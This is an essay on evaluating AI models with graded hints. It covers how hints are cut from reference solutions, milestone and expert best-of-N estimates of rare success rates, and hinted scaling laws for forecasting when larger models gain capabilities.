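The other difficulty is that correlation is the wrong standard for ruling an ability out. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since the proxy then accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the target, and Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 25% elsewhere in the paper. But even a strongly correlated proxy can fail to flag a model that does the target task by an unusual route. And a component that nearly every model passes will correlate with almost nothing, yet if the target task requires it, a model that fails it cannot do the target task.

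## Graded hints and how to measure the help they give

Evaluators who use a proxy task have to argue that it resembles the original task. Graded hints avoid part of that argument because evaluators keep the original task and give the model part of the solution, adding more until it succeeds. This turns a task that every model fails into a series of easier tasks, some of which current models can do.

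### Cutting a solution into hints

The evaluators divide a reference solution into stages and write one prompt for each stage, containing the task and all the help up to that point. The *hint level* is the amount of help in the prompt, and level zero is the original task. The model attempts every level many times, and the evaluators record its success rate at each level. These results are *hint-graded proxy data*, because they stand in for results from models that have the capability.

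The tools, time limit and rule for success have to stay the same across all versions of the task. If graders were more lenient on the hinted versions, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from the hint or the grading.

A harmless puzzle shows how the cutting works. Ten people vote, six for Ada and four for Ben, and an official counts the votes one at a time. In how many orders can the votes come so that Ada is ahead after every vote? Present models find this easy, but suppose that a weaker model attempts it 100 times at each of five levels, with these invented results:

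| Hint level | What the model receives, on top of the earlier hints | Obstacle removed | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None | 0 |
| 1 | A fact: there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k positions out of n | Not knowing the formula | 2 |
| 2 | An idea: if Ada gets the first vote but a tie comes later, swap the two names in every vote up to the first tie, which gives an order that starts with Ben | Not seeing the trick | 55 |
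| 3 | A plan: count all the orders, count those that start with Ben, double that number and subtract it from the total | Not organising the steps | 60 |
| 4 | Completed steps: there are 210 orders in all, and 84 of them start with Ben | Slips in the counting | 99 |

At level 4 the model only has to work out 210 − 2 × 84, which is 42. (Ada finishes ahead, so every order that starts with Ben must reach a tie. The swap pairs those 84 orders with 84 that start with Ada and reach a tie later.)

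Success jumps from 2 to 55 once the model has the idea, so the missing idea was what held it back, not the formula. The plan adds little, and the last rise suggests that the model often makes mistakes in the counting. The top level also checks the test itself. If a model fails even when only a subtraction remains, the grader or the tools are probably broken.

The four types of hint also differ in what they imply about danger. Anyone with a search engine can supply a missing fact, so a model that needs only facts is close to being useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Supplying a missing idea may require a rare expert. Completed steps save labour and remove chances to make a mistake, which matters most in long tasks.

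A single hint often does several of these things. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated task in which an agent has to buy parts and get lamps made within a budget. A hint told the agent where to buy parts, who could wire them, and that phone stands work well but are scarce. One model's average rose from 1.0 lamp per trial to 9.2. The hint made the most difference to the stands, where the unaided agent's problem was poor judgement, even though the hint looks like a list of facts. The unaided agent had turned down folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with the budget.

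The order of the hints affects how much each one appears to help. In the voting puzzle, the plan seems to add little only because the model already had the idea. If the plan had come first, it might have raised the score to 60 without the idea, since a model can follow the instruction to double and subtract without knowing why it works. To separate the two effects, evaluators have to test each hint alone as well as both together.

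Evaluators can also make hints by cutting a solution by length. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a paper about training models on problems too hard for them, gives the model increasingly long opening portions of the reference solution to complete. When the portion reaches 100%, the model has to verify the solution instead, which is a different skill. The paper also uses a series of five written hints, ranging from feedback on a failed attempt to a paraphrase of the whole solution. Cutting by length is easy to automate, but the first 30% may contain the decisive idea in one solution and only set up the notation in another.

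*Scaf-GRPO* (2025), also about training, sorts hints by type. A strong model receives each problem with its reference solution and extracts the knowledge the problem requires, an outline of the plan and the numbered steps. This makes the hint levels more comparable between problems, although somebody still has to judge where knowledge ends and a plan begins.

Evaluators have to remove the final answer from any hint, or the model can copy it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to do this for two sets of hard exam questions. A leading model produces solutions, a grader keeps the correct ones, and a model then rewrites each so that it stops just before the last step and never states the answer. This yields ten solutions per problem, and each hinted attempt uses one, so the results depend less on the quirks of a single solution.

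### Separating models that all score near zero

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) reported an early result with graded hints in *Graders should cheat*. They compared two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 448 graduate-level science questions and on a set of mathematics problems that both models solved less than 10% of the time. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke each human-written solution into three standalone hints that didn't reveal the answer. Each Gemini model gave eight responses per problem at each hint level.

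With no hints, the two models scored nearly the same. For the mathematics problems this was partly by design, since Zhou and colleagues had picked ones that both models failed. One or two hints produced a clear gap between the models' scores. With all three hints the gap almost closed, as success on the mathematics problems rose from almost zero to about 80%. A test separates models best when it is neither too hard nor too easy for them, and hints let evaluators move an existing task into that range without writing a new one. The pattern held when other models wrote the hints and when the number of hints changed.

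Hints also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro on the unhinted problems, but it gained less from each hint, and Flash eventually overtook it by more than 30 percentage points. Using a hint is therefore partly a separate skill from solving the problem. A model that does well with two hints isn't necessarily closer to solving the problem alone, which complicates forecasts based on hinted scores.

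The paper is mainly about another use for reference solutions, which is giving them to automated graders. On Olympiad-level mathematics, this raised the correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades and those of human experts by 0.37, to 0.71. A solution that evaluators prepare for hints can therefore also help them grade answers that no exact rule can mark.

The cybersecurity benchmark *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle by giving agents different levels of information. It asks them to reproduce 1,507 already repaired flaws in widely used software. At level 0, an agent gets only the program's code. Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw, level 2 adds its location, and level 3 adds the repair. At every level, the same automatic check accepts an answer only if it triggers a flaw in the old version of the program and not in the repaired one.

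An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and about 9% at level 1, and did much better at levels 2 and 3. At level 0 the agent gets no description of the flaw but is still graded on finding that particular one, so it may find a different genuine flaw and get no credit. In separate open-ended searches, agents found flaws that nobody had reported before. The 3.5% is therefore a fair measure of how often the agent rediscovers a particular flaw, but it underestimates the agent's ability to find flaws in general.

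*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) follows this design with three levels of information instead of four. Its agents try to break into real web applications and spread through simulated company networks. At the lowest level, an agent gets only a starting point. At higher levels, it also learns where to look and then what kind of weakness to expect. The best of the six systems tested succeeded on 16.1% of web tasks and 31.7% of network tasks at the lowest level. With more concrete hints, it succeeded on 33.0% and 46.3%.

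So part of the system's shortfall without help came from searching in the wrong places. The paper's web tasks also support this, since the same system detected 35% of flaws two interactions away from the starting page but 11% of those six away. But most tasks remained unsolved even with the extra information, so search was not the only obstacle.

These levels also correspond to situations that real attackers face. The top level of CyberGym imitates the period after a company has published a fix but before all its customers have installed it, when any attacker can get the same hint by studying the fix. Evaluators worried about misuse therefore need to ask which hints a malicious person could supply, because a model that succeeds with only those hints is already dangerous in that person's hands.

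### Estimating a success rate too low to observe

A natural way to measure a hint is by how much it multiplies the success rate. A hint that raises success from 5% to 40% doubles it three times, which could be called three bits of help. This measure doesn't work when the model fails in every unaided run, as it does for the abilities that concern evaluators most.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed two ways to address this problem. Both use human help to get the model through the task, then estimate how often it would have succeeded without that help.

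The milestone method divides the task into stages that the model has to complete in order. The model attempts each stage separately and starts each from a correct state, as if it had already done everything before. This is the "completed steps" type of hint. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

Here Mᵢ means that the model completes milestone i.

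Suppose a task has two stages and the model passes each 1 time in 20, so it completes the whole task 1 time in 400. If evaluators run the whole task 100 times, there is a 78% chance that they see no successes. If they run each stage 100 times, they can expect about five successes at each, and their estimate of the whole-task success rate has about a tenth of the variance. Both approaches take similar effort, because each stage is only part of the task.

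When a model cannot get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues turn to a method they call *expert best-of-N*. At every step the model proposes N possible actions, and the evaluators sort them by the probability that the model assigns to them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the action at position i, the help counts as

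log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. To estimate a success rate from this help, the evaluators give each choice a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is its position in the list, and multiply the weights together. The weights for a single choice add up to 1 over all possible positions, so they can serve as probabilities.

For example, suppose a task takes three steps, and the expert picks the first action at step one, the third at step two and the second at step three. The help is log₂(2) + log₂(12) + log₂(6) ≈ 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 = 7.2 bits. The estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%.

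Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both methods on tasks that models could sometimes complete unaided, so they could compare each estimate with the true success rate. They ran ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, that involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic and mathematics questions. Both methods reduced variance but underestimated the true success rate.

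The milestone method worked well when its main assumption held. When Højmark and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate result in the prescribed order, the true success rate fell inside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any attempt that reached the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten.

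The estimate was too low because agents can reach the right answer without passing the milestones in order. For example, an agent might pass the first milestone in 10% of attempts and finish half of those, then finish by a different route in another 15%. Its true success rate is 20%, but the milestone estimate is 5%. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each step depends on the last, which suits the method, and they expect the error to grow on complex tasks. Someone repairing a large program, for instance, can often fix the faults in any order.

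The correct starting states can also introduce error. Phuong and colleagues used human-written states. These may be tidier than anything the model would have produced, which makes the next stage too easy, or so unfamiliar that the model struggles to continue from them. Højmark and colleagues instead started most stages from the model's own successful attempts. The product of the stage success rates then estimates how often the model succeeds by the prescribed route, so apart from sampling error it should not exceed the model's true success rate.

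Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates had little correlation with the true success rates and were too low for every task. The weights cause these errors. If nearly every action the model proposes would make progress, the expert picks the first one. The weight should then be close to 1, because the model needed no help, but the formula gives 1/2. A task of ten such steps, which the model would almost always complete alone, therefore gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

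The formula is more accurate on hard steps. Suppose that useful and useless actions appear on a very long list in random order. If 1% of the actions are useful, the weight averages 0.96%, which is almost right. If 90% are useful, it averages only 47%. Most of the underestimate therefore comes from easy steps, and it builds up in long tasks made mostly of them.

A detector that relies on underestimates loses sensitivity, and Højmark and colleagues concluded that expert best-of-N is unreliable for decisions about safety. It is also laborious, because an expert has to read several proposals at every step, but it can reveal rare behaviour in tasks without natural milestones. The researchers recommend borrowing methods that engineers and physicists use to estimate the probability of rare events. One of these, subset simulation, resembles the milestone method but draws its starting states from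 the whole range of ways the system could have reached them.

### "Does not think to" and "cannot"

Hints are more reliable for finding out why a model fails. *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 puzzles made of line drawings with no written rules, so a solver has to work out from the pictures what each puzzle asks. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 26.7%. That score alone doesn't show whether models fail to find the rules or to apply them.

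To separate these explanations, the researchers chose ten puzzles and wrote two hints for each. One stated the rule behind the puzzle. The other, a control, described only how to represent the puzzle's state, to test whether any extra text or guidance would help. Three models attempted each puzzle three times with no hint, three times with each hint alone and three times with both. The success rate was 12.2% with no hint, 16.7% with the control hint, 51.1% with the rule and 57.8% with both. So most of the gain came from the rule.

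The effect differed by type of puzzle. On the three puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, the models never succeeded unaided but succeeded in 23 of 27 attempts once they had the rule, so discovery was clearly the obstacle. On the logic puzzles, success rose only from 3.7% to 22.2%, so the models also had trouble applying the rule. The weakest of the three models, GPT-6 Luna, reached 16.7% overall with the rule, compared with 70% for Astra. Luna and Astra may therefore score zero on the same puzzle for different reasons.

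In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) used hints to test whether models make a scientific mistake because they don't think to avoid it or because they can't. In their benchmark, an agent measures the thermal properties of a simulated material. It designs heating experiments, fits a supplied simulator of heat flow to the data, and reports each property with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In some tasks the supplied simulator is wrong. For example, it may leave out a glued joint in the sample. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, 56% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 49% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

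The researchers gave the three Claude models one of three short hints:

- **General scientific practice**, such as checking whether the errors of a fit have a pattern. This produced a small gain for Opus and none for the others.
- **A warning about overconfidence**, which told the models to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong. This had no effect on any of them.
- **Astra's strategy**, which is to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and base the answer on those data. This improved the models' scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, on a measure that penalises wide ranges and penalises ranges that miss the truth much more heavily.

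The models mostly followed the hinted strategy, so part of the problem was that they had not thought of it themselves. How much the hint helped depended on the flaw. It solved the problem for Opus and Sonnet when the material's conductivity changed with temperature, a flaw that only required heating the sample gently. It did not help with the glued joint, where the agent had to reason about which part of the sample each thermometer was measuring. Estimates moved closer to the truth overall, but the models also narrowed their ranges, so the share of ranges containing the true value rose by at most 7 percentage points.

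Weston and colleagues had written the strategy hint after watching Astra solve the same tasks, so they could have tailored the hint to those tasks. They therefore preregistered a repeat with newly generated tasks and found gains of a similar size.

The Claude models' apparent inability to do the rest was limited to the default reasoning setting. When the researchers removed the hints and raised the models' reasoning effort to the highest setting, Opus's score improved 23-fold and its ranges contained the true value 93% of the time. To do so, it wrote about 20 times as much text per task.

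Success after a hint is more informative than failure. If a model succeeds after receiving an idea, it can do the remaining work. If it still fails, it may lack the ability, but the hint may also have been unclear or the model may have needed more time. An evaluator therefore also needs strong elicitation before concluding that a model cannot do the task.

### Hints that lower scores

More help can lower a model's score, as Roig (2025) found in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*. The benchmark, built by the company Kamiwaza AI, tests agents on routine office work such as looking up figures in a database. Roig studied how models failed two of the database tasks and then wrote easier versions that addressed those failures. Roig added an instruction to inspect the structure of the database first and gave a confusing column a clearer name.

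On the simpler task, which requires one figure, the average score across models rose from 19.6 out of 30 to 29.3. On the harder task, which requires six, the average rose only from 5.8 to 7.3, and the best model in the benchmark, Qwen3-235B, fell from about 70% to 57.5% over two sets of 240 attempts.

Roig traced the fall to two changes in the model's behaviour. With the hints, it more often capitalised values such as "active", as though following a database convention, although the instructions gave them in lower case. It also stopped looking at samples of the real data to check its assumptions. This second change can explain only a small part of the fall, because the model had made such checks in only 15 of 480 attempts without hints. Even if every check had turned a wrong answer into a right one, losing them would explain only about 3 of the 12 percentage points.

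A hint can also steer a model towards a method it cannot carry out. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 twenty tasks drawn from published AI research, with and without a description of the reference solution. They designed these hints so that an experienced researcher who followed them could get about 80% of the score. The model's average score fell from 24.0 without the hints to 13.9 with them.

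The hints did help on two kinds of task that call for exploration, designing loss functions and designing rewards (formulas that score a model's performance during training). The score rose from 13.0 to 22.7 on loss design, but it fell from 22.7 to 1.0 on augmenting training data. Wu and colleagues explain that the model tried to copy the reference method and made small coding errors that ruined the result. Without hints, it had chosen a simpler method that it could implement.

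This is a problem for anyone who uses hint levels to measure how far a model is from success. An evaluator who ran only the hinted version of the data task would have concluded that the model was nearly helpless, when it could do a fair part of the work unaided. For dangerous tasks, a reference solution written by a specialist may likewise suit specialists better than a model, which may have an easier route of its own.

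Vague hints often do very little. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports an experiment on 116 situations in which an agent has to do things in the right order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. A reminder to consider "possible dependencies among task requirements" changed the success rates of six agents by between −2.8% and +5.2%. When the researchers added a worked example, three agents improved by 11 to 17 percentage points, but the best agent fell from 89.7% to 85.3%. The drop is five situations out of 116, which could be chance. Still, a capable model has little to gain from an elementary hint and may do worse with one.

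Evaluators can guard against most of these problems. They can run the task without hints whenever they run it with them, and include a control hint that adds text without the crucial content, as in the puzzle experiment. They can write hints from several solutions, so that a model is more likely to get one it can use. They can also count a model as succeeding at a given hint level if it succeeds with that much help or less. This prevents a hint that hurts performance from hiding an ability, but it gives the model more attempts at levels with more help, which evaluators have to allow for when they compare success rates.

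### No hints without a solution

Every method that cuts a solution into hints needs an existing solution. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gets its solutions from a leading model, which works for exam questions that such a model can sometimes answer. For a task that every model fails, people have to write the solution and make sure it is right. If the solution is wrong, the hints mislead models and the scores at the higher hint levels are meaningless.

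This requirement is hard to meet for the worst dangers. No evaluator has a reference solution for designing a novel weapon of the kind that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers, and nobody should write one, because a correct and complete solution divided into easy steps is what the safeguards are meant to keep out of circulation. Evaluators can use hints on harmless proxies instead, but they must then argue again that the proxy resembles the target.

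Expert best-of-N loosens the requirement slightly, because the expert only needs to recognise an action that makes progress, not know the whole solution. But this becomes less dependable as the model's ability approaches or exceeds the expert's. A model with a better approach may propose a step that the expert doesn't understand, and the expert will pass over it and record that the model needed help.

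Another partial remedy is to use discoveries that people made after a model's training data ends. Evaluators can divide the published solution into hints, but the model has not seen it and has to work out the missing parts itself. This comes closer to testing for original work than an old exam question does. Each task is useful only for a short time, because the solution can enter the next model's training data.

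## Whether a weak model with hints predicts a stronger model without them

Hints let evaluators see a current model succeed at a task it can't do alone. To learn about future models from this, they must also assume that helping a weak model has much the same effect as making it more capable. If so, evaluators could use a weak model with hints in place of a stronger one to test whether a detector flags it, or use a series of hinted results to forecast how large a model must be to succeed unaided.

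Forecasting can work even if the premise fails on some attempts. It is enough that a given amount of help raises the average score over many problems as much as a given amount of extra training does, and that this equivalence is steady enough to estimate from small models. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports a similar result outside language models. Jones trained many systems to play Hex, a board game that is easier on a smaller board, and results on small boards predicted well how much computing power a system would need on larger ones.

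For language models, the main evidence is *Hinted Scaling Laws*, by van Adrichem, Bailey, Kuditipudi and colleagues at Stanford University. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small models and extend to large ones. Scaling laws accurately predict how well a model will guess the next word of a text, but they are much less reliable for test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found a close fit in only 39% of cases. Hard tests have a more basic problem: the small models all score near zero, so there is no trend to extend.

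### Three ways to adjust the help

The Stanford researchers varied the hint level, H, in three ways.

Truncation gives the model the first part of a reference solution, so H = 0.3 means the first 30%. Masking hides words at random throughout the solution, so at H = 0.3 the model sees 30% of the words. Both methods need only a reference solution and a change to the prompt.

Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the weaker model writes it. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. The method adds the two models' scores:

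s = z_model + H × z_teacher

Suppose the weak model gives "add" a score of 2 and "subtract" a score of 0, while the teacher gives them 0 and 3. At H = 0, the weak model chooses "add" 88% of the time. At H = 1, the two models' scores add up to 2 for "add" and 3 for "subtract", so the pair chooses "subtract" 73% of the time. Both models then continue from the chosen token. As H grows, the teacher's scores come to determine the choice entirely. In the main experiment, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, and its prompt contained the full reference solution and a request to solve the problem another way.

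### The law and its exchange rate

The researchers fitted one formula to the results for all model sizes and hint levels:

L(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

L(C, H) is the predicted accuracy at hint level H. The other symbols are:

- C is the model's scale, the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that went into training it. Adding 1 to C means ten times the compute. Where that number is unavailable, C is the logarithm of the number of parameters.
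- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- β₁ and β₂ set how far scale and help move a model along the curve, and β₃ sets the curve's position.
- L, standing alone, and A are the lowest and highest levels of the curve. A can be below 1, because some problems may defeat a model even with the most help.
- F is a floor under the prediction, which keeps it flat until the curve rises above that level.

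Scale and help enter only through the sum β₁C + β₂H, so any two cases with the same sum have the same predicted accuracy. Adding a hint of level H raises the sum by β₂H. Extra scale of β₂H/β₁ raises it by the same amount. The hint is therefore worth multiplying the training compute by

10^(β₂H/β₁)

Take invented values of β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 6. A hint level of 1/3 adds 2 to the sum, and so does one unit of C, so the hint is worth a tenfold increase in compute. The full hint, H = 1, is worth a thousandfold increase. With β₃ = −48, a floor of 0 and a curve that runs from 0 to 1, the formula gives these accuracies:

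| Training compute | H = 0 | H = 1/3 | H = 2/3 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOPs | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 10^21 FLOPs | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 10^22 FLOPs | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 10^23 FLOPs | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

An evaluator who has only the two smallest models can hardly tell them apart without hints, since one succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts and the other once in 3,000. With the full hint, they score 1.8% and 12%. The evaluator can estimate β₁ from the difference between the two models and β₂ from the differences between hint levels. The formula then gives the unhinted score of a model with a thousand times the second model's compute. A single model would not be enough, however many hints it received, because estimating β₁ requires comparing models of different sizes.

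This forecast assumes that β₁, the benefit of extra scale, is the same at every hint level, because the formula has no term that lets it vary. The evaluator measured β₁ at high hint levels, where scores are large enough to see, and then applied it at level zero. If extra scale improves the use of hints more than it improves unaided work, the forecast will overestimate the stronger model's unaided ability, and in the opposite case it will underestimate it.

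One way to check the formula is to plot scale against hint level and draw lines through the points of equal accuracy, which should be straight and parallel above the floor. The measured lines were roughly straight and parallel for truncation and masking, with the largest departures near the floor, and closer to straight and parallel for logit mixing. With six fitted numbers per family, the formula's average error was 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Fitting separate curves for every model and every hint level, which takes at least 42 numbers, gave an average error of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

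### How close the forecasts came

The most thorough test used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with one recipe at 12 levels of compute, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Without hints, every model below 10^22 FLOPs scored 2% or less, and the largest model scored 25.9%. A logit-mixing law fitted only to models of at most 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. A standard law fitted to the unhinted scores of the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and its prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOPs.

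A wider test averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking, which are easier to apply. Besides Delphi, it included three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma 3 models, and it used competition mathematics (AIME) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. Hinting cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3, and the averaged forecast beat the standard one in 17 of 19 comparisons. The 19 comparisons aren't independent, since they come from five pairings of a model family with a test, each refitted with different numbers of small models.

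The standard law was also a weak baseline, because almost any curve fits scores near zero. Using the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the largest would score close to 100% on AIME, but the largest scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3.0 points. A less naive method first estimated how well a model would predict the text of the solutions, then converted this into accuracy. When the conversion was fitted only to small Delphi models, this method was off by 16 to 24 points.

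Two of the findings count against the premise. On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, forecasts were much too low with masking and much too high with truncation. If the formula is right, different hints should lead to the same forecast for H = 0, even if their exchange rates differ. Averaging the forecasts happened to cancel the errors, but the premise gives no reason to expect this on another task.

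The other finding is that the same H can mean different amounts of help in logit mixing, because a teacher has more influence over a model whose own preferences are weak. When the researchers tried the method on Qwen2.5 with a teacher from the same family, some smaller models outscored larger ones at intermediate hint levels. At H = 1, when the teacher and the model it was helping preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice prevailed 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with one 14 times its size. Rescaling the teacher's scores reduced the forecasting error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, though the researchers chose this fix after seeing the problem. On Delphi, the weak model and teacher together did better at moderate and high hint levels if the researchers ignored the weak model's scores. Accuracy at those levels partly reflects how little the weak model interferes with its teacher,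 which isn't obviously the same as ability.

Some hints cannot improve a forecast. Suppose the hint gives the model the final answer with probability H. A model with unaided accuracy a then scores H + (1 − H)a, so every model with a = 0 scores H, and the results don't show which of them is closest to success. More generally, *Hinted Scaling Laws* proves that if a model's hinted accuracy depends only on the hint level and its unhinted accuracy, no forecasting method can get more out of the hinted results than out of the unhinted ones, so a useful hint must separate models that all score zero without it.

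### Ranking models that all score near zero

A less demanding use of hints is to rank weak models. The Stanford researchers chose seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. One truncated hint per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five unhinted attempts on AIME, and about as accurately as six on HLE. Masking did no better than a single unhinted attempt on AIME, because some model families gained more from hints than others. Reducing attempts this much would be valuable for tests of agents. The researchers estimate that a single attempt at AISI's simulated cyberattack costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model.

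*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the premise on agents. The researchers wanted to predict which base models (models trained only to predict text) would become good coding agents after further training. Base models almost never finish such tasks because they can't operate the tools. The researchers therefore took successful runs by stronger models, found the first step at which the repaired program passed its tests, and gave the base models everything up to that step. Each of ten base models then had 16 chances to continue. Their ranking almost exactly matched that of their fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (rank correlation 0.988).

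The result doesn't show how much larger a model must be before it succeeds alone. The help also covers every step except one decisive action, so the test can't measure whether a model would have reached that action by itself.

### When the hint gives away the hard part

Suppose a task requires an idea, which a model finds with probability d, followed by work that it completes with probability e. Its unaided success rate is d × e. A hint that contains the idea sets d to 1, so the hinted score measures only e. If three models of increasing size score 20%, 50% and 80% with the idea and 0% without it, the hinted scores show a clear upward trend in e. They would be the same whether the next model could find the idea one time in ten or no model would find it for many years.

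Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, used 182 hard mathematics problems to measure separately how well models find the key idea and how well they use it. When they gave 12 models the key observation behind each solution, without the steps, scores rose by 18 to 30 percentage points. When they asked models to state that observation from the problem alone, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 59% of problems and Qwen3.6-27B on 25%. With the observation supplied, Qwen solved 79% and GPT-5.4 mini 72%. A hinted test would therefore hide GPT-5.4 mini's large advantage in finding ideas.

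It would not have misled anyone about which model solves more of these problems, because Qwen was also slightly ahead without hints (53% to 51%). Qwen often found the idea partway through a long attempt, even when it couldn't state it at the start. GPT-5.4 also drafted the reference observations, which human experts then checked, and this may have favoured the smaller model related to it. The results are more worrying for tasks where a model never finds the idea by working on the problem, which may include designing a novel weapon.

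Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, directly tested whether results with hints predict results without them, but for longer reasoning rather than more training. Four models each attempted 57 olympiad problems three times, with up to 1.6 million tokens per attempt. In some runs, the model received a hint of at most 25 words sketching a correct strategy. One forecasting method took the success rate without hints after a short attempt and added the improvement from longer reasoning in the runs with hints. Its forecasts were off by an average of about 15 successes out of 171, compared with 6 for a method that ignored the hints.

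The sketches made the forecast inaccurate because they removed most of the need for longer reasoning. With a sketch, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 162 of 171 attempts within the first eighth of the budget, so the extra time could add almost nothing. Without a sketch, it used the time to find a strategy. Hasan and colleagues reduced the average error to 4.6 by using the sketches only to estimate how well a model carries out a strategy, and using unaided runs to estimate how often it finds one. But this method needs some unaided successes. Without them, the estimate of how often the model finds a strategy is zero, and so is the forecast for any length of reasoning.

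Hints that stop short of the key idea might show whether a model is getting closer to finding it. With truncation, evaluators could look at the hint levels just before the decisive step. But they may not get smooth curves like those in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, because each of those averages over dozens or hundreds of problems whose key ideas come at different points in the solution. On a single task, success may stay at zero and then jump, as it did in the voting puzzle, leaving no gradual slope to extend back to H = 0. An evaluation with a handful of dangerous tasks is more likely to show jumps like this than a smooth curve.

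Hints can also fail to help with the hardest part of a problem. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six models a plan for each of 354 mathematics problems, and then the plan with the correct answers to its intermediate steps. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, it could solve every tested step separately but failed the whole problem even with those answers. Removing problems with suspected grading errors reduced the range to 24% to 37%. The researchers had selected problems on which one small model showed a similar pattern, so these shares don't describe mathematics problems in general. A stronger model can still solve a problem that a weaker model fails even with extra help. On one problem, Qwen3-8B failed all eight attempts with the plan and the answers, while gpt-oss-20b succeeded in six of eight with the same help.

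As with GPT-4o and the Gemini models, a model's unaided strength did not determine how much it gained from help. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest accuracy per unaided attempt, at 28.4%, compared with 25.7% for gpt-oss-20b. But with help, gpt-oss-20b could solve an additional 15.0% of the problems, and DeepSeek only an additional 11.3%. If a new generation of models is better at using help than the last, an exchange rate between help and unaided ability learned from the old generation will be wrong for the new one.

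### From school mathematics to dangerous abilities

The Stanford researchers suggest that hinted laws could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities, but they didn't try any safety tests. Their benchmarks are mathematics and academic questions with short answers that a program or another model can mark, and none requires a model to act over many steps.

The main results also exclude any model family in which every model, including the largest, scored zero without hints, on the grounds that the correct forecast is then trivially zero. But evaluators don't know the largest model's score in advance. When no existing model has a dangerous capability, they have to predict whether the next one will still score zero, and a method that predicts 10% when the true score is zero raises a false alarm. The main results therefore don't show how often hinted forecasts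 raise such false alarms.

The forecasts may also be too coarse. An error of 3 percentage points matters little when the true score is 26%, but an evaluator may want to know whether a model will succeed 1% of the time. In the invented example above, the difference between 1% and 4% corresponds to about a fivefold difference in training compute. In the Delphi experiment, the fitted floor was 2.5%, so the law could not have predicted a success rate below that. Evaluators could use such a law to predict that a model is about to become good at a task, but it would be of little use for predicting the first rare successes.

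Random variation in training is another source of error. Two models with the same size and data can differ because training starts from different random numbers, set by a seed. The Delphi forecasts used three seeds for most levels of compute, and their mean error was 3.3 points over nine sets of fitted models. With one seed per level, the mean error was 10.2 points. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to train each one three times.

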